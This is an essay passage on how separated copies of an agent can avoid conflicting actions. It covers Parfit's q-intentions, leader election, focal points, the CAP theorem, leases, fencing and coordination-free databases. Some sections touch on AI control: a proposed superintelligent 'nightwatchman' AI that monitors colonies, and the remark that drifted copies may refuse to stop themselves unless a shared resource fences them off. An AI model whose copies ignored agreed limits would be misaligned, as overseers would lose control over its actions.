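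In Oesterheld's solution, each program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Eventually one of the nested programs cooperates without running a simulation, so all the programs above it cooperate too. This takes (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 if ε is one per cent. A larger ε saves time but makes the program cooperate more often with one that always defects.

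With three players, each program has to simulate two others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε they multiply faster than they finish. They solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and that count sets how many levels of simulation it may use. It passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so they have fewer levels left and the process ends. Copies could draw up such a list before they split and each remember it.

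Programs can also reason about each other without running each other. Suppose that each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Although each decision depends on the other, both programs will cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make P true. The programs can prove this conditional, so they can prove P, and both cooperate. *Acausal normalcy* recommends arguments of this kind because they don't nest inside one another as simulations do. Cooper and colleagues caution that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

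East and West have a simpler option, because both remember the agent as it was at noon. East can simulate that fixed earlier version, which doesn't simulate anyone, and assume that West will do what that version would do. But each copy then responds to the noon version instead of the other copy. If an applicant sends one request for 80 to both offices and tells them so, the noon version would pay. East therefore expects West to pay and holds back to avoid paying twice. West reasons the same way, and the applicant gets nothing.

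The copies avoid this if each works out one policy for both. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version of this idea by the computer scientist Wei Dai. Before looking at its own input, the algorithm considers every possible policy *f* and calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) U(E),

where the sum covers every possible course of events E, M(*f*, E) is how likely E is if the algorithm follows *f*, and U(E) is how good E would be. It picks the policy with the highest total and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for its actual input. Since the calculation uses nothing that happened after noon, East and West get the same answer without simulating each other. For the duplicated request, the policy might be that East pays and West does not. The opposite policy would be just as good, so the copies also have to break ties in the same way. (A later section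 deals with finding the best joint policy.)

### Far Coordination

For colonies around distant stars, a partition may last for thousands of years or never end. *Far Coordination*, an essay that its author calls "early and rough thoughts", proposes a way for such colonies to keep acting together. It relies on the fact that a computation gives the same result wherever and whenever it runs. Before a colony ship leaves, the parent civilisation fixes its system of government and the colony sets up a matching one. Copies of the parent's leaders could then fill the same posts in the colony. Or the colony could choose its own leaders and carry simulations of the parent's, while the parent keeps simulations of the colony's. Each side would consult the simulations before important decisions, following rules agreed in advance about how much weight to give them.

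Such a simulation gives the same conditional prediction that East can make about West. If aliens offer the colony an alliance, the colony can describe the offer to the simulated leaders and learn what the parent would have said when the colony left. It can't learn whether the parent has since joined the aliens' enemies. The method is therefore more useful to a colony that wants to act as its parent would have wished than to one whose best choice depends on what the parent is doing now.

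Even that use depends on the simulations staying accurate. New experiences may change the real leaders' values or how they make decisions. The leaders may also die or lose power, leaving the colony to consult simulations of people who no longer decide anything. Small copying errors also add up. If a simulation has a 99 per cent chance of matching the original on each decision, and each decision affects the next, the chance of it matching on 100 decisions in a row is about 37 per cent.

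The essay suggests running a simulation many times on the same question to average out random errors, but an error in the copy itself would produce the same wrong answer every time. The essay also proposes backups or successors trained in the same values in case leaders die. Its two main remedies for drift are freezing the leaders' values and ways of deciding, or having the leaders meet periodically to compare decisions and make new simulations.

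Freezing values works at any distance, but it ends the kind of moral and political change that people have had for most of history. If only the leaders' values are frozen, citizens may come to find them archaic or even dystopian, so the essay considers freezing the citizens' values too. A civilisation with frozen values may also adapt badly to surprises.

Colonies in regular contact can change, but they have to stay close enough to keep in contact. The essay suggests meeting perhaps every hundred years for a colony at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and every million years for more distant ones. Regular contact between galaxies may not be feasible. Colonies that limit neither how far they spread nor how much they change may end up as strangers who compete for resources or go to war.

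As a compromise, the essay proposes a fixed constitution for everyone, with regular contact inside each galaxy or cluster of galaxies and free change within the constitution's limits. Somebody would still have to get the constitution right before the colonies leave. And as in any closely coordinated civilisation, if one colony destroys itself through its own behaviour, the others are likely to make the same mistake.

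### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes fixing much less in place. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founds. It would prevent the colony from seizing others' resources, causing astronomical suffering, doing anything that might destroy the universe, or launching a probe without a nightwatchman. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves as they liked. The colonies wouldn't need to predict each other in detail, because each would know what the others' nightwatchmen would prevent.

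The reason to act in advance is that punishment would come too late, since news that one galaxy had conquered another might take millions of years to reach the neighbours. Forethought argues that among billions of galaxies that slowly drift apart, some colony is bound to go badly wrong.

Forethought acknowledges that a bad set of rules could become permanent, and wants people to settle the rules only after long reflection. It would also let legitimate authorities update them later. Over such distances, though, an update would reach some nightwatchmen long before others, and until it reached them all, they would enforce different rules.

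If all the nightwatchmen shared one design, a flaw in it would put every colony at risk. Using different designs would avoid that, but it would also make it more likely that at least one design is flawed. If each of ten designs independently has a one per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is almost ten per cent. A single unguarded colony might be enough to destroy everything within its reach.

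The nightwatchman would also need to monitor a great deal, possibly every large industrial site in a star system, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy. To address this, Forethought suggests limiting enforcement to the gravest harms and perhaps switching the nightwatchmen off once galaxies are too far apart to affect each other. Nothing would then prevent a colony from causing suffering within its own galaxy. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only these narrow rules.

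## Can an agent plan for its own division?

A civilisation that sends out colonies has to write rules for people it will never meet. The man in the maths exam has an easier job, because once he has decided which hand gets the longer calculation, the half controlling that hand does it without having to be given an order or agree to one.

"Intention" is an awkward word for such a decision if the halves go to separate bodies and never reunite. People ordinarily intend only their own actions, and if neither resulting person is the original man (a later section discusses this), their actions are not his. Parfit therefore introduced the *q-intention*, or quasi-intention. It leads to action as an intention does, but the person who forms it need not be the person who acts on it. Someone about to divide could q-intend to continue his present career as one of the resulting people and to try something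 new as the other.

The dividing man only has to make up his mind, because both of the resulting people will wake with it already made up. He is therefore doing more than hoping that someone else will act. A shopkeeper who wants her daughter to take over the business, by contrast, has to persuade her. Parfit wrote "as one of them" instead of "that one of them" to convey how directly the man's decision carries over.

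An agent's control weakens if its copies divide again. Parfit imagined beings that reproduce by splitting in two. The first being can direct what its immediate successors do, and they can direct theirs, but a remote descendant may carry out none of the first being's intentions.

### Which one am I?

In a footnote, Parfit sets two conditions. The man can form different q-intentions for the two resulting people only if he can tell them apart in advance, for example as the left-hander and the right-hander. He can be confident that they will carry out these q-intentions only if he has reason to believe that neither will change his mind after the division.

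*Intentions and Personal Identity* (2005) raises a difficulty with the first condition, using a later version of Parfit's example in which one resulting person, Righty, is to roam the world and the other, Lefty, is to stay at home. Both inherit the whole plan, so Righty wakes up intending that Righty roam and that Lefty stay at home. He can't act on either intention until he realises that he is Righty. Someone with an ordinary intention to travel may have to keep track of the time, but not of who he is.

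In *Impersonal Intentions*, Morgan (2018) describes a shopper who intends that the Messy Shopper stop making a mess, but keeps making one because he doesn't know that he is the Messy Shopper. Righty would be in the same position if he woke in the dark and couldn't tell which body he had.

The objection does show that a q-intention is less direct than Parfit suggested, though how much this matters depends on the copies' circumstances. In the exam, each half can feel which hand it controls. Two copies of a program running on identical machines may have no comparable cue unless someone gives each a name it can read. So the original must be able to tell the copies apart beforehand, and each copy must be able to tell afterwards which one it is.

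A dividing agent might try to avoid the problem by making a plan that doesn't specify who will act. Morgan describes "worldly" intentions, which are intentions that something should happen, such as that a certain rock should cease to exist. The man in the exam could intend only that the longer calculation get done. Neither half would then need to know which half it was, but both would inherit the intention and start on the longer calculation.

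Copies that inherit the same unassigned intention can also get in each other's way. If a man divides while intending to find his lost wallet, each resulting person is less likely to find it than if he were searching alone, because the other may find it first. *Intentions and Personal Identity* adds that the interference gets worse in longer plans. Suppose the man needs both his wallet and his keys to go shopping, and each copy is equally likely to find either item first. Half the time, one copy finds the wallet and the other finds the keys, so neither can go.

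### Duty and desire

Dividing can't resolve every conflict a person faces, even if the copies are labeled and don't change their minds. Parfit's example is a man torn between duty and desire. If he divided and assigned one copy to duty and the other to desire, Parfit writes, the copy assigned to duty "would face the same dilemma".

Suppose the man ought to stay and nurse his father but longs to go to sea. The copy that stays inherits all of the longing. Knowing that somebody else is at sea doesn't satisfy it, because he wanted to go himself. He still has the same two options, with the same reasons for each. Perhaps a firm enough resolution, made before the split, would keep him at the bedside. But the man could have made that resolution without dividing, so the split adds nothing to his willpower.

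Whether one copy can fulfil a duty for both depends on the duty. If the duty is to make sure the father has a nurse, one copy can stay with him and the other can sail with a clear conscience. But if the man had been tempted to steal, one copy's honesty would not excuse the other's theft.

Dividing is much more useful to someone who wants two things done and doesn't mind who does them. A man who wants the garden dug and the accounts finished by noon loses nothing by giving one job to each copy. East and West are in this position, because each wants the fund's money to reach the right applicants and neither cares which office sends it.

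### Why identical copies choose alike

Suppose the agent has forgotten to assign the tasks. Its two copies wake in identical rooms with the same list of two jobs, and both choose by the same deterministic procedure. They will therefore pick the same job.

Identical processors can fail to take on different roles even when no partition stops them from communicating, as the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed in 1980. She studied leader election, in which exactly one processor in a network must declare itself leader. The leader can then give the others separate names and tasks. Angluin proved that in many symmetrical networks, no deterministic procedure lets identical, unnamed processors elect a leader.

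*Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives a short proof for processors in a ring that all work in step:

1. At the start, all the processors are in the same state.
2. If they are all in the same state at the beginning of a round, they all send the same messages, so each also receives the same messages from its neighbours.
3. Since they all run the same program, with the same state and the same incoming messages, they all move to the same next state.
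4. They therefore stay alike in every round, and if one of them declares itself leader, so do all the rest.

Angluin's theorem covers more than rings. Boldi, Shammah and colleagues state it in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*: electing a leader is impossible if the network can be mapped onto a smaller one so that every processor's immediate surroundings look the same in both. For example, a ring of eight processors can be wrapped twice around a ring of four. Two processors on opposite sides of the large ring then land on the same spot in the small one, and the messages they receive may never make them differ.

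A difference in timing can help two identical copies divide the work. Boldi and colleagues note that two linked processors cannot elect a leader if they always act at the same instant, but can if only one acts at a time, because the first to move has then done something the second has not. Two copies with a working telephone could probably agree on their jobs this way. Both might begin to say "I'll take the first job", but sooner or later one would speak slightly before the other. This doesn't work during a partition, because neither copy can find out who moved first.

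### Coins and labels

A copy can also make itself different by tossing a coin. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method for agents that can exchange one round of messages. Each agent draws a string of random bits and sends it to the others, and the agents use the order of the strings to decide who does what. This works unless two strings are the same, which becomes very unlikely as the strings get longer.

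Copies that cannot exchange anything have to act on their coins without comparing them. With two copies and two tasks, there are four equally likely outcomes, and in two of them the copies choose different tasks. With three copies and three tasks there are 27 outcomes, of which only 6 give each copy a task of its own. (A later section shows what copies can do with random numbers that they drew together before the split.)

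| Copies and tasks | Each copy chooses at random | Agent assigns tasks by label beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 in 4 (50%) | Always |
| 3 | 6 in 27 (22%) | Always |
| 4 | 24 in 256 (9%) | Always |
| 10 | About 1 in 2,800 | Always |

No cleverer way of randomising improves on these figures. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if N copies choose independently among K tasks, all with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose differently is at most

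(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Two copies are most likely to choose different tasks when each is equally likely to pick any task. If each has a 90 per cent chance of picking the first of two tasks, they choose different tasks only 18 per cent of the time. Having more tasks than copies makes a clash less likely. Two copies choosing among ten applicants, each equally likely to pick any of them, choose different ones 90 per cent of the time, although eight applicants then get no visit.

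Randomness is also harmful when the copies need to do the same thing. Two copies that each toss a fair coin match only half the time, whereas without the coins they would always match. Yuan and colleagues call this double difficulty the symmetry trap.

If copies can see that they have collided, they can toss again. The chance of ten collisions in a row is 1 in 1,024, though no number of tosses makes success certain. East and West wouldn't know to toss again, because neither sees what the other has chosen.

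The last column of the table shows the reason for Parfit's first condition. The rule "The east office takes the first task and the west office the second" never fails if each copy knows its office, remembers the rule and follows it. Different labels alone are not enough. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of an AI model try to clear eight balls from a table within ten steps, without exchanging messages. A ball counted only if exactly one copy reached for it. With no randomness in their answers, the copies never finished, even when the researchers named one Leader and the other Follower. Both kept reaching for the same ball because the names didn't settle which copy should take which ball.

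Asking each copy to predict what the other would do helped when they had to split up, but the predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with more than 90 per cent when both had to take the same target. Yuan and colleagues got better results by having each copy first work out whether the task called for splitting up or joining together, and then take the part its role implied. Across all their tests of this type, success rose from 71.1 per cent with prediction to 99.6 per cent with the new method. The copies could see each other's earlier moves, but hiding those moves made no significant difference to the new method's results. So if the agent has given its copies labels but no tasks, they may still be able to work out the missing rule, as long as they all arrive at the same one.

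### Why keep an inherited intention?

Parfit's second condition is that neither copy changes its mind about what was decided before the split. Suppose the copy in the east office remembers deciding that whichever copy worked there would take the duller job. Nobody can make it take that job, and it could easily reconsider.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks the same question about undivided people. He argues that people decide what to do in advance partly because careful thought takes longer than the moment of action allows, and partly because they need to coordinate with other people and with the rest of their own plans. An intention is little use for either purpose if its owner keeps reconsidering it, so the default is not to reconsider.

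A change in the facts doesn't always override that default. Bratman imagines someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might prefer the concert. But reconsidering takes time, and he has arranged the rest of his evening around the theatre, so even a better choice may not be worth the trouble. People usually decide whether to reconsider by habit, not calculation, and Bratman counts such a habit as reasonable if it serves a person well enough over the long run. A habit of keeping plans is useful partly because it earns other people's trust, since it is worth going out of one's way to meet a friend who rarely cancels.

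Reconsidering creates a further problem for separated copies. A single person who changes his mind about which of two errands to run first still runs both. But if East switches to West's job while West keeps to the plan, both do West's job and East's is left undone. Suppose each copy independently has a one in ten chance of switching. Both jobs still get done if neither copy switches (81 per cent of the time) or if both do (1 per cent). In the remaining 18 per cent, one job is left undone.

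Copies that reconsider their plan using the same reasoning are more likely to switch together, but this ensures that both jobs get done only if they reason about the whole arrangement. If both conclude that the east and west offices should swap jobs, each job is still covered. But if each copy considers only which job it would prefer, both choose the more pleasant one and the other is left undone.

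Bratman doesn't think a person should keep to a plan when changing it would obviously be worth the trouble. He and Edward McClennen disagree over a puzzle in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes only a bout of sickness. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain by drinking. McClennen holds that a resolute person would drink anyway, because only someone who would go through with it can form the intention and get the money. Bratman replies that by the afternoon a person who thinks about it can see that drinking is pointless.

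A copy with the duller job is not in this position if it still cares about the shared aim. Its work has yet to bring its benefit, and if the other copy is keeping to the plan, no one else will do the job. But suppose each copy cares only about how its own life goes. The agent may have had good reason, before the split, to plan for one copy to do the dull work, and the copy that gets it may find that it gains nothing by carrying on. On McClennen's view it should carry on regardless, while Bratman's gives it no reason to once this is obvious. (A later section deals with copies that learn something which counts against the plan.)

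Bratman adds that someone designing an AI planner can take McClennen's side. The designer can build in whatever habits of reconsideration work best over the long run, without having to justify them to the machine each time. An agent preparing to divide is a designer of this sort, but its copies will think as it does, so if it tends to question whether a rule really applies on a given day, they will too.

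In later work Bratman looked for a deeper reason to keep to plans. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he came to argue that people govern themselves only if they act from a reasonably coherent standpoint, which someone who ignores his own long-term plans lacks. This would give a copy a reason to keep to the plan as long as it regards the plan as its own, but not if it has come to see the plan as the wishes of somebody who no longer exists.

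### Continuing a plan without discussion

No agent can assign every task in advance, so its copies will often have to complete an unfinished plan. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) studies how agents with a common goal can do this without negotiating or committing to a joint policy. In *implicit coordination*, each agent considers the task from the others' points of view and chooses steps that let the others see what to do next.

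*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) gives the example of a father who calls a post office employee to say he wants to collect a birthday present. He doesn't ask where it is. The employee knows it is at the second of two post offices, sees that the father can't collect it without knowing this, and tells him.

Agents can fail to reach a shared goal even when each has a sound plan. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2016) describes two agents, either of whom could complete a task alone, but each plans for the other to do it. Either plan would be sure to work if both agents followed it, but each follows its own, so both wait.

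Two copies with the same planning method and the same information will produce the same plan, but that plan can still leave them waiting for each other. If both conclude "East does it", the task gets done once. If both conclude "The other one does it", neither acts. If both conclude "I do it", the task gets done twice, which is harmless if the task is to switch off a lamp but expensive if it is to pay an applicant.

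Implicit coordination is much less effective during a partition because it normally relies on agents hearing or watching one another. The employee could help only because the father rang. East can still choose actions that West needn't know about. If the agent never set a spending limit, East might spend no more than 50, which leaves West free to spend the other 50 whatever has happened in the east office. This prevents overspending only if West thinks of the same limit.

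### Focal points

Often several plans are equally good, and the copies need to pick the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can do this without communicating if one option stands out, which he called a *focal point*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes focal points as a way for people to settle choices that are formally equivalent. For example, if two friends lose each other in a market square with one fountain and forty identical stalls, they could meet anywhere, but both go to the fountain because each expects the other to think of it.

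Which option stands out depends on how people see the situation. Amornbunchornvej (2026), in *Collective Counterfactual Planning*, notes that theories of focal points assume people represent the situation in the same way. An agent's copies start out doing so, and they also share memories that strangers do not. If the agent bought lunch at a particular stall that morning, its copies could meet there, although the stall wouldn't stand out to anyone else. The copies lose this advantage as their interests and habits diverge.

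Even matching gets harder with more copies. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested eleven AI models in games between two teams, each made up of two or three copies of the same model. In one game, both teams did better the closer they came to dividing their members among the actions in the same proportions. Two models beat the baseline when there were two actions, but none did when there were three. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that each extra action multiplies the ways the other copies might divide, which makes their choices harder to guess.

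A focal point can also be unhelpful when copies need to separate. If the two friends had agreed to search different parts of the square for a lost child, the fountain would attract both of them. Copies that need to separate must find an *assignment* that stands out, such as giving the first name on a list to the office that comes first in the alphabet. East would then visit Adams and West would visit Brown. The reverse assignment would work equally well, so each copy must still expect the other to choose the alphabetical one. Yuan and colleagues mention an experiment by Hayler and others in which AI agents knew that their partner was an identical copy and still didn't settle on a convention. East and West can probably rely on the alphabet for two names on a list, but an agent that knows it is about to divide can decide beforehand which office will take the first name.

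## How can separated copies avoid working against each other?

Dividing the applicants by name stops East and West from visiting the same person, but the two offices can still spend the same money. Engineers face this problem when several computers share records. They have proved that no method solves it completely, but they have developed several partial remedies that an agent could adopt before it splits.

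### The CAP theorem

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. The initials gave the CAP theorem its name. Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it for a very simple shared record, a single value that clients can read or overwrite at any of several computers, or nodes. They define the three properties as follows:

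- *Atomic consistency*: the nodes together behave like one node that handles requests one at a time. A read that begins after a write has finished must return the value written, or a later one.
- *Availability*: every request that reaches a working node eventually gets a response, with no limit on how long this takes.
- *Partition tolerance*: the other two guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

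The theorem is that in a network without clocks, no algorithm guarantees both availability and atomic consistency in all fair executions, including those in which messages get lost. (In a fair execution, no working node waits forever for its turn to act.)

Two nodes are enough for the proof. Suppose some algorithm guarantees both. East and West each run one node, the value is 100, and every message between them is lost.

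1. A client tells East to change the value to 20. By availability, East eventually confirms the change.
2. After that, another client asks West for the value. By availability, West eventually answers.
3. West has heard nothing from East, so its local history is the same as if nobody had changed the value. In that case the only correct answer would be 100, so West answers 100 now too.
4. The read began after the write had finished, so atomic consistency requires the answer 20. This contradicts the assumption.

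Gilbert and Lynch prove that the impossibility remains even if all nodes' clocks run at the same rate and messages either arrive within a known time or never arrive. But clocks let a node limit outdated answers to cases where a message was lost, because it can detect the loss by waiting longer than a message and its reply could take. Without clocks, a node can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one, so a service that always responds will sometimes give wrong answers even when every message eventually arrives.

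Designers who rely on a real network can't rule out partitions, so they have to choose between consistency and availability, but only while the link is down. The popular summary that they can pick any two of the three properties overlooks this. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) points out that engineers already knew of this trade-off in the 1970s. Maintaining the illusion of a single record may require delaying operations until the partition ends.

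### From records to agents

The theorem suggests that when a partition divides an agent, a copy must sometimes either refuse to act or risk contradicting the other. West has 100 on its ledger and a request for 80. It can pay and risk overspending the fund, or hold back and risk turning away an applicant the fund could have helped.

This translation is loose, because the theorem concerns reading and writing a value, and a payment is neither. The fund's dilemma follows instead from the earlier argument about East's local history, though that argument and the theorem both rely on one copy being unable to tell two situations apart. An agent also has more options than a node, since an applicant may be content to hear "Come back tomorrow", which is not a valid answer to a read request. But the theorem's definition of availability sets no deadline for a response, while Gilbert and Lynch (2012),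 in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, note that in most real systems a response that comes late enough is as bad as none.

"Consistency" is also a narrower idea than not working against each other. If West gives out an applicant's old telephone number, it has violated atomic consistency but probably done little harm. And two copies with identical, up-to-date records can still work against each other if their aims have come to differ.

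The choice arises only when the right action depends on what the other copy has done. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of a service that returns π to 100 decimal places. It falls outside the theorem's scope because any number of separated copies can do it correctly without communicating.

### Majority rule

One way to prevent contradictions is to let a group of copies act only if it contains more than half of all the copies. If five copies split into three and two, the group of three may act and the group of two must wait. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so two separate groups can never both have a majority.

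The overlap also preserves memory. Suppose a payment counts only after three of the five copies have recorded it. Any later group of three includes at least one copy that remembers the payment, so the group can work out the true balance even if the other two copies have vanished.

Two copies gain nothing from the majority rule. When East and West lose contact, neither has a majority, so the fund pays nobody until the link returns. They could add a third copy, North, that makes no payments but keeps records and votes. An office that can reach North may then go on paying, as long as North records each payment first. If East and West can both reach North, North can tell each what the other has spent, so the partition does no harm. An office that can reach neither of the others stops paying. With a fourth copy, the group could still lose only one member and keep paying, because a majority of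 four is three.

The copies must count their majority out of all existing copies, not just those that answer. Suppose there are five copies, and A, B and C lose contact with D and E. If D and E counted only each other, they would see two votes out of two and carry on. The copies therefore need to know how many of them exist, which is hard to guarantee for software that anyone with access can duplicate. If an engineer on D and E's side assumes C has died and restarts it from a backup, there are now two Cs. Both groups then count three votes out of five, and both act.

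Majority rule prevents conflicting decisions, but it can't guarantee that the copies will reach one. Gilbert and Lynch recount a 1985 result by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson: if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one member might crash, no method guarantees that a group will agree. Practical methods reach agreement once messages have arrived on time for long enough, provided that fewer than half of the members have crashed. Google's Chubby, which other Google systems use to decide which machine is in charge of what, works this way and stops rather than give a wrong answer. Google usually runs all the servers of a Chubby group in one data centre, where partitions are rare, so it seldom has to stop.

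### Permission that runs out

Two copies can also take turns, with a time limit on each turn. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed such time-limited permissions for computers that keep local copies of shared files.

Suppose that a copy may pay only while it holds a permission that lasts 60 minutes, and that East holds it and renews it regularly with West while the link works. When the link fails, East can no longer renew the permission, so it may keep paying until the 60 minutes are up and must then stop. West can't tell from the silence whether East is still running, but once the permission has certainly expired, West can start paying either way.

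West has to wait a little longer than an hour, because the clocks may disagree. If each clock is accurate to 1 per cent:

- East's clock may run slow, so 60 minutes on it may last 60 / 0.99 ≈ 60.6 real minutes.
- West's clock may run fast, so it may show 60.6 × 1.01 ≈ 61.2 minutes when that time has passed.

West therefore waits about 61.2 minutes by its own clock. In general, if a permission lasts *L* and the clocks have an error of *e*, the wait must be *L*(1 + *e*)/(1 − *e*). With an error of 10 per cent, West would have to wait more than 73 minutes.

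East should also start counting when it asks for a renewal, and West when it grants one. Because the request always comes before the grant, a slow message can only make East stop early. If East started counting when West's reply arrived, it might still be paying when West began to pay.

The length of the permission is a compromise. If it lasts 60 minutes, a six-minute partition will usually pass without a handover, but if East's office burns down, no payments go out for up to an hour. If it lasts one minute, West can take over within about a minute, but the copies must renew constantly and even a brief fault can cause a handover. Gray and Cheriton found that short permissions performed well for their files.

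Taking turns isn't enough to protect the fund. When West takes over shortly after one o'clock, it knows that East has stopped paying but not how much East has paid. West's ledger still shows 100, but East may have spent 80. East's permission would need a spending limit as well as a time limit. If East could spend at most 30 in its hour, West could treat all 30 as gone and safely pay out the other 70. A time limit alone is enough when the only danger is that both copies act at once, or when the new holder can inspect what the old one did, as with a file on a shared disk.

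### Fencing

Even a careful copy can act after its permission expires. The computer scientist Barbara Liskov notes that synchronization methods keep clocks close together with very high probability but can't guarantee it. A copy with a perfect clock can still be late. Suppose East checks the time at 12:59, sees it has a minute left and starts a payment. Its computer then freezes for ten minutes. When the computer recovers, East finishes the payment, unaware that West took over several minutes earlier.

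*Fencing* moves the check from the copies to the resource they share. Each new permission carries a higher number than the last, and the resource rejects any command whose number is lower than the highest it has received. Suppose East held permission 7 and West takes over with permission 8. West sends the bank its number and asks for the balance. If East's late payment, numbered 7, arrives after West's message, the bank rejects it. If the payment arrives first, the bank accepts it, and the balance West receives already reflects it.

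Engineers also use "fencing" to mean switching off the suspect copy. GitHub's servers tried this in 2012, and as a result both machines in some pairs shut down. A delayed shutdown command, like a delayed payment, can be out of date by the time it arrives.

Fencing requires a resource that both copies can still reach and that checks commands as they arrive. East and West's bank settles only at the end of the day, so it can't fence off either copy. If it checked each payment against the true balance, neither copy could overspend, and East could infer from a refusal that West had been spending. Colonies around distant stars are unlikely to share such a resource.

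But where fencing is possible, it stops disobedient copies as well as late ones, because a bank, for example, can refuse expired permissions. Majority rule and time limits don't offer this protection. They rely on each copy to stop itself, and a copy whose aims have drifted may decide not to. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee likewise excludes machines that misbehave in arbitrary ways.

### When no coordination is needed

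All these remedies make some copy wait, but often no copy needs to. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out when this is so in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*. They start with a rule, or invariant, that the records must always satisfy, and a set of actions that copies may take. Each copy acts alone and refuses only actions that would break the rule in its own records. The copies merge their records later.

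The actions are *invariant confluent* if any two states that copies can reach in this way from a common starting point merge into a state that also satisfies the rule. In symbols, *I*(*D*₁ ⊔ *D*₂) must be true for every such pair, where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two states, ⊔ is merging and *I* is the rule.

Bailis and colleagues prove that copies can act without coordinating, respond to every request, eventually arrive at the same records and never break a given rule if and only if their actions are invariant confluent. This means that merging two states the copies can reach, each of which satisfies the rule, always produces a state that also satisfies it. Each copy then only has to check its own records. If the actions are not invariant confluent, there are two states that each satisfy the rule but break it when merged. Suppose a partition separates two copies, and each receives the requests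 that lead to one of these states. Neither copy can detect a problem, so both carry out their requests, and the merged records break the rule.

Whether copies can act alone therefore depends on the rule and the action together.

| Rule | Action | Can copies act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Every employee has a surname | Any change | Yes |
| No two employees have the same ID | Give a new employee a particular ID | No |
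| No two employees have the same ID | Give a new employee any unused ID | Yes, if each copy has its own range of IDs |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | No |
| There is always at least one user | Remove a user | No |
| The balance stays above a minimum | Deposit | Yes |
| The balance stays above a minimum | Withdraw | No |

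A small change to the task can remove the need to coordinate. Suppose two copies are assigning ID numbers, and no two people may have the same one. If one copy gives Stan the ID 5 while the other gives it to Mary, the merged records will contain a duplicate. This can't happen if one copy uses only odd numbers and the other only even ones.

When copies must coordinate, they can often limit it to one step. Bailis and colleagues examined a standard database test, modelled on a wholesaler's business, and found that ten of its twelve rules needed no coordination. The other two required order numbers to run in sequence. Their program processed each order under a temporary number and assigned the final one at the end, so it spent less than 0.2 per cent of its time waiting for that step. On 200 servers it handled 12.7 million new orders a second, 25 times the previous best. Similarly, during a partition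 East could interview applicants and prepare large payments, leaving only the final approval until the link returns.

The method protects only the rules someone has thought to write down. If the agent's only rule is that the fund must not overspend, an applicant can collect 80 by asking each office for 40, and no copy will have broken the rule.

### Conclusions that new information can't overturn

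The CALM theorem covers conclusions as well as changes to records. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) state in *Keeping CALM* that several computers can share a program's work and get consistent results without coordinating if and only if the program is monotonic. A program *P* is monotonic if more input never makes it withdraw any output, so that *S* ⊆ *T* implies *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*).

They compare two tasks for networked computers. In the first, the computers look for deadlocks, in which several jobs are stuck because each is waiting for another. A computer that finds a closed circle of waiting jobs can report it immediately, because nothing it hears later will break the circle. In the second, the computers look for stored data to delete because no program uses it any more. A computer that knows of no use for an item still has to hear from all the others before deleting it, since any of them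 might be using it. Similarly, once East has received requests for 60, it can conclude that the fund has received requests for at least 60, but not that nobody has applied to West.

Ameloot and colleagues proved the theorem for a particular model of database queries, and *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) proves it using a simple model of distributed computing. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends it to tasks with more than one acceptable answer and derives both the CAP theorem and invariant confluence from the same condition. A task can remain available and consistent through a partition exactly when all the answers that separated copies might give can fit into one permitted answer at the end.

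His example is an election with three voters and two candidates. A copy that has seen two votes for the same candidate can announce the winner. A copy that has seen one vote for each can safely say "no winner yet", but it can't safely declare a draw, because the third vote may still arrive.

Hellerstein identifies three common kinds of decision that violate the condition: putting simultaneous events in order, choosing among competing candidates, and ruling out information that may still arrive. An agent that expects to divide could check its tasks for such decisions.

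Even such a decision needs no messages if only one copy is ever allowed to make it. In the election, each voter can fill in their ballot during a partition because nobody else can fill it in. Some databases give every record a single owner, which alone decides the order of changes to it. If the agent assigns each applicant to one office, East and West can't both pay the same person. But they can still overspend, because the money has no single owner.

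### Dividing the fund

The agent can divide the money so that each copy owns a share. Bailis and colleagues describe a bank that splits a balance of $100 among five servers, each of which can then pay out $20 without contacting the others. Similarly, East and West can each have a limit of 50. These limits make the payments invariant confluent, because each office's records show at most 50 spent there, so the merged total can't exceed 100.

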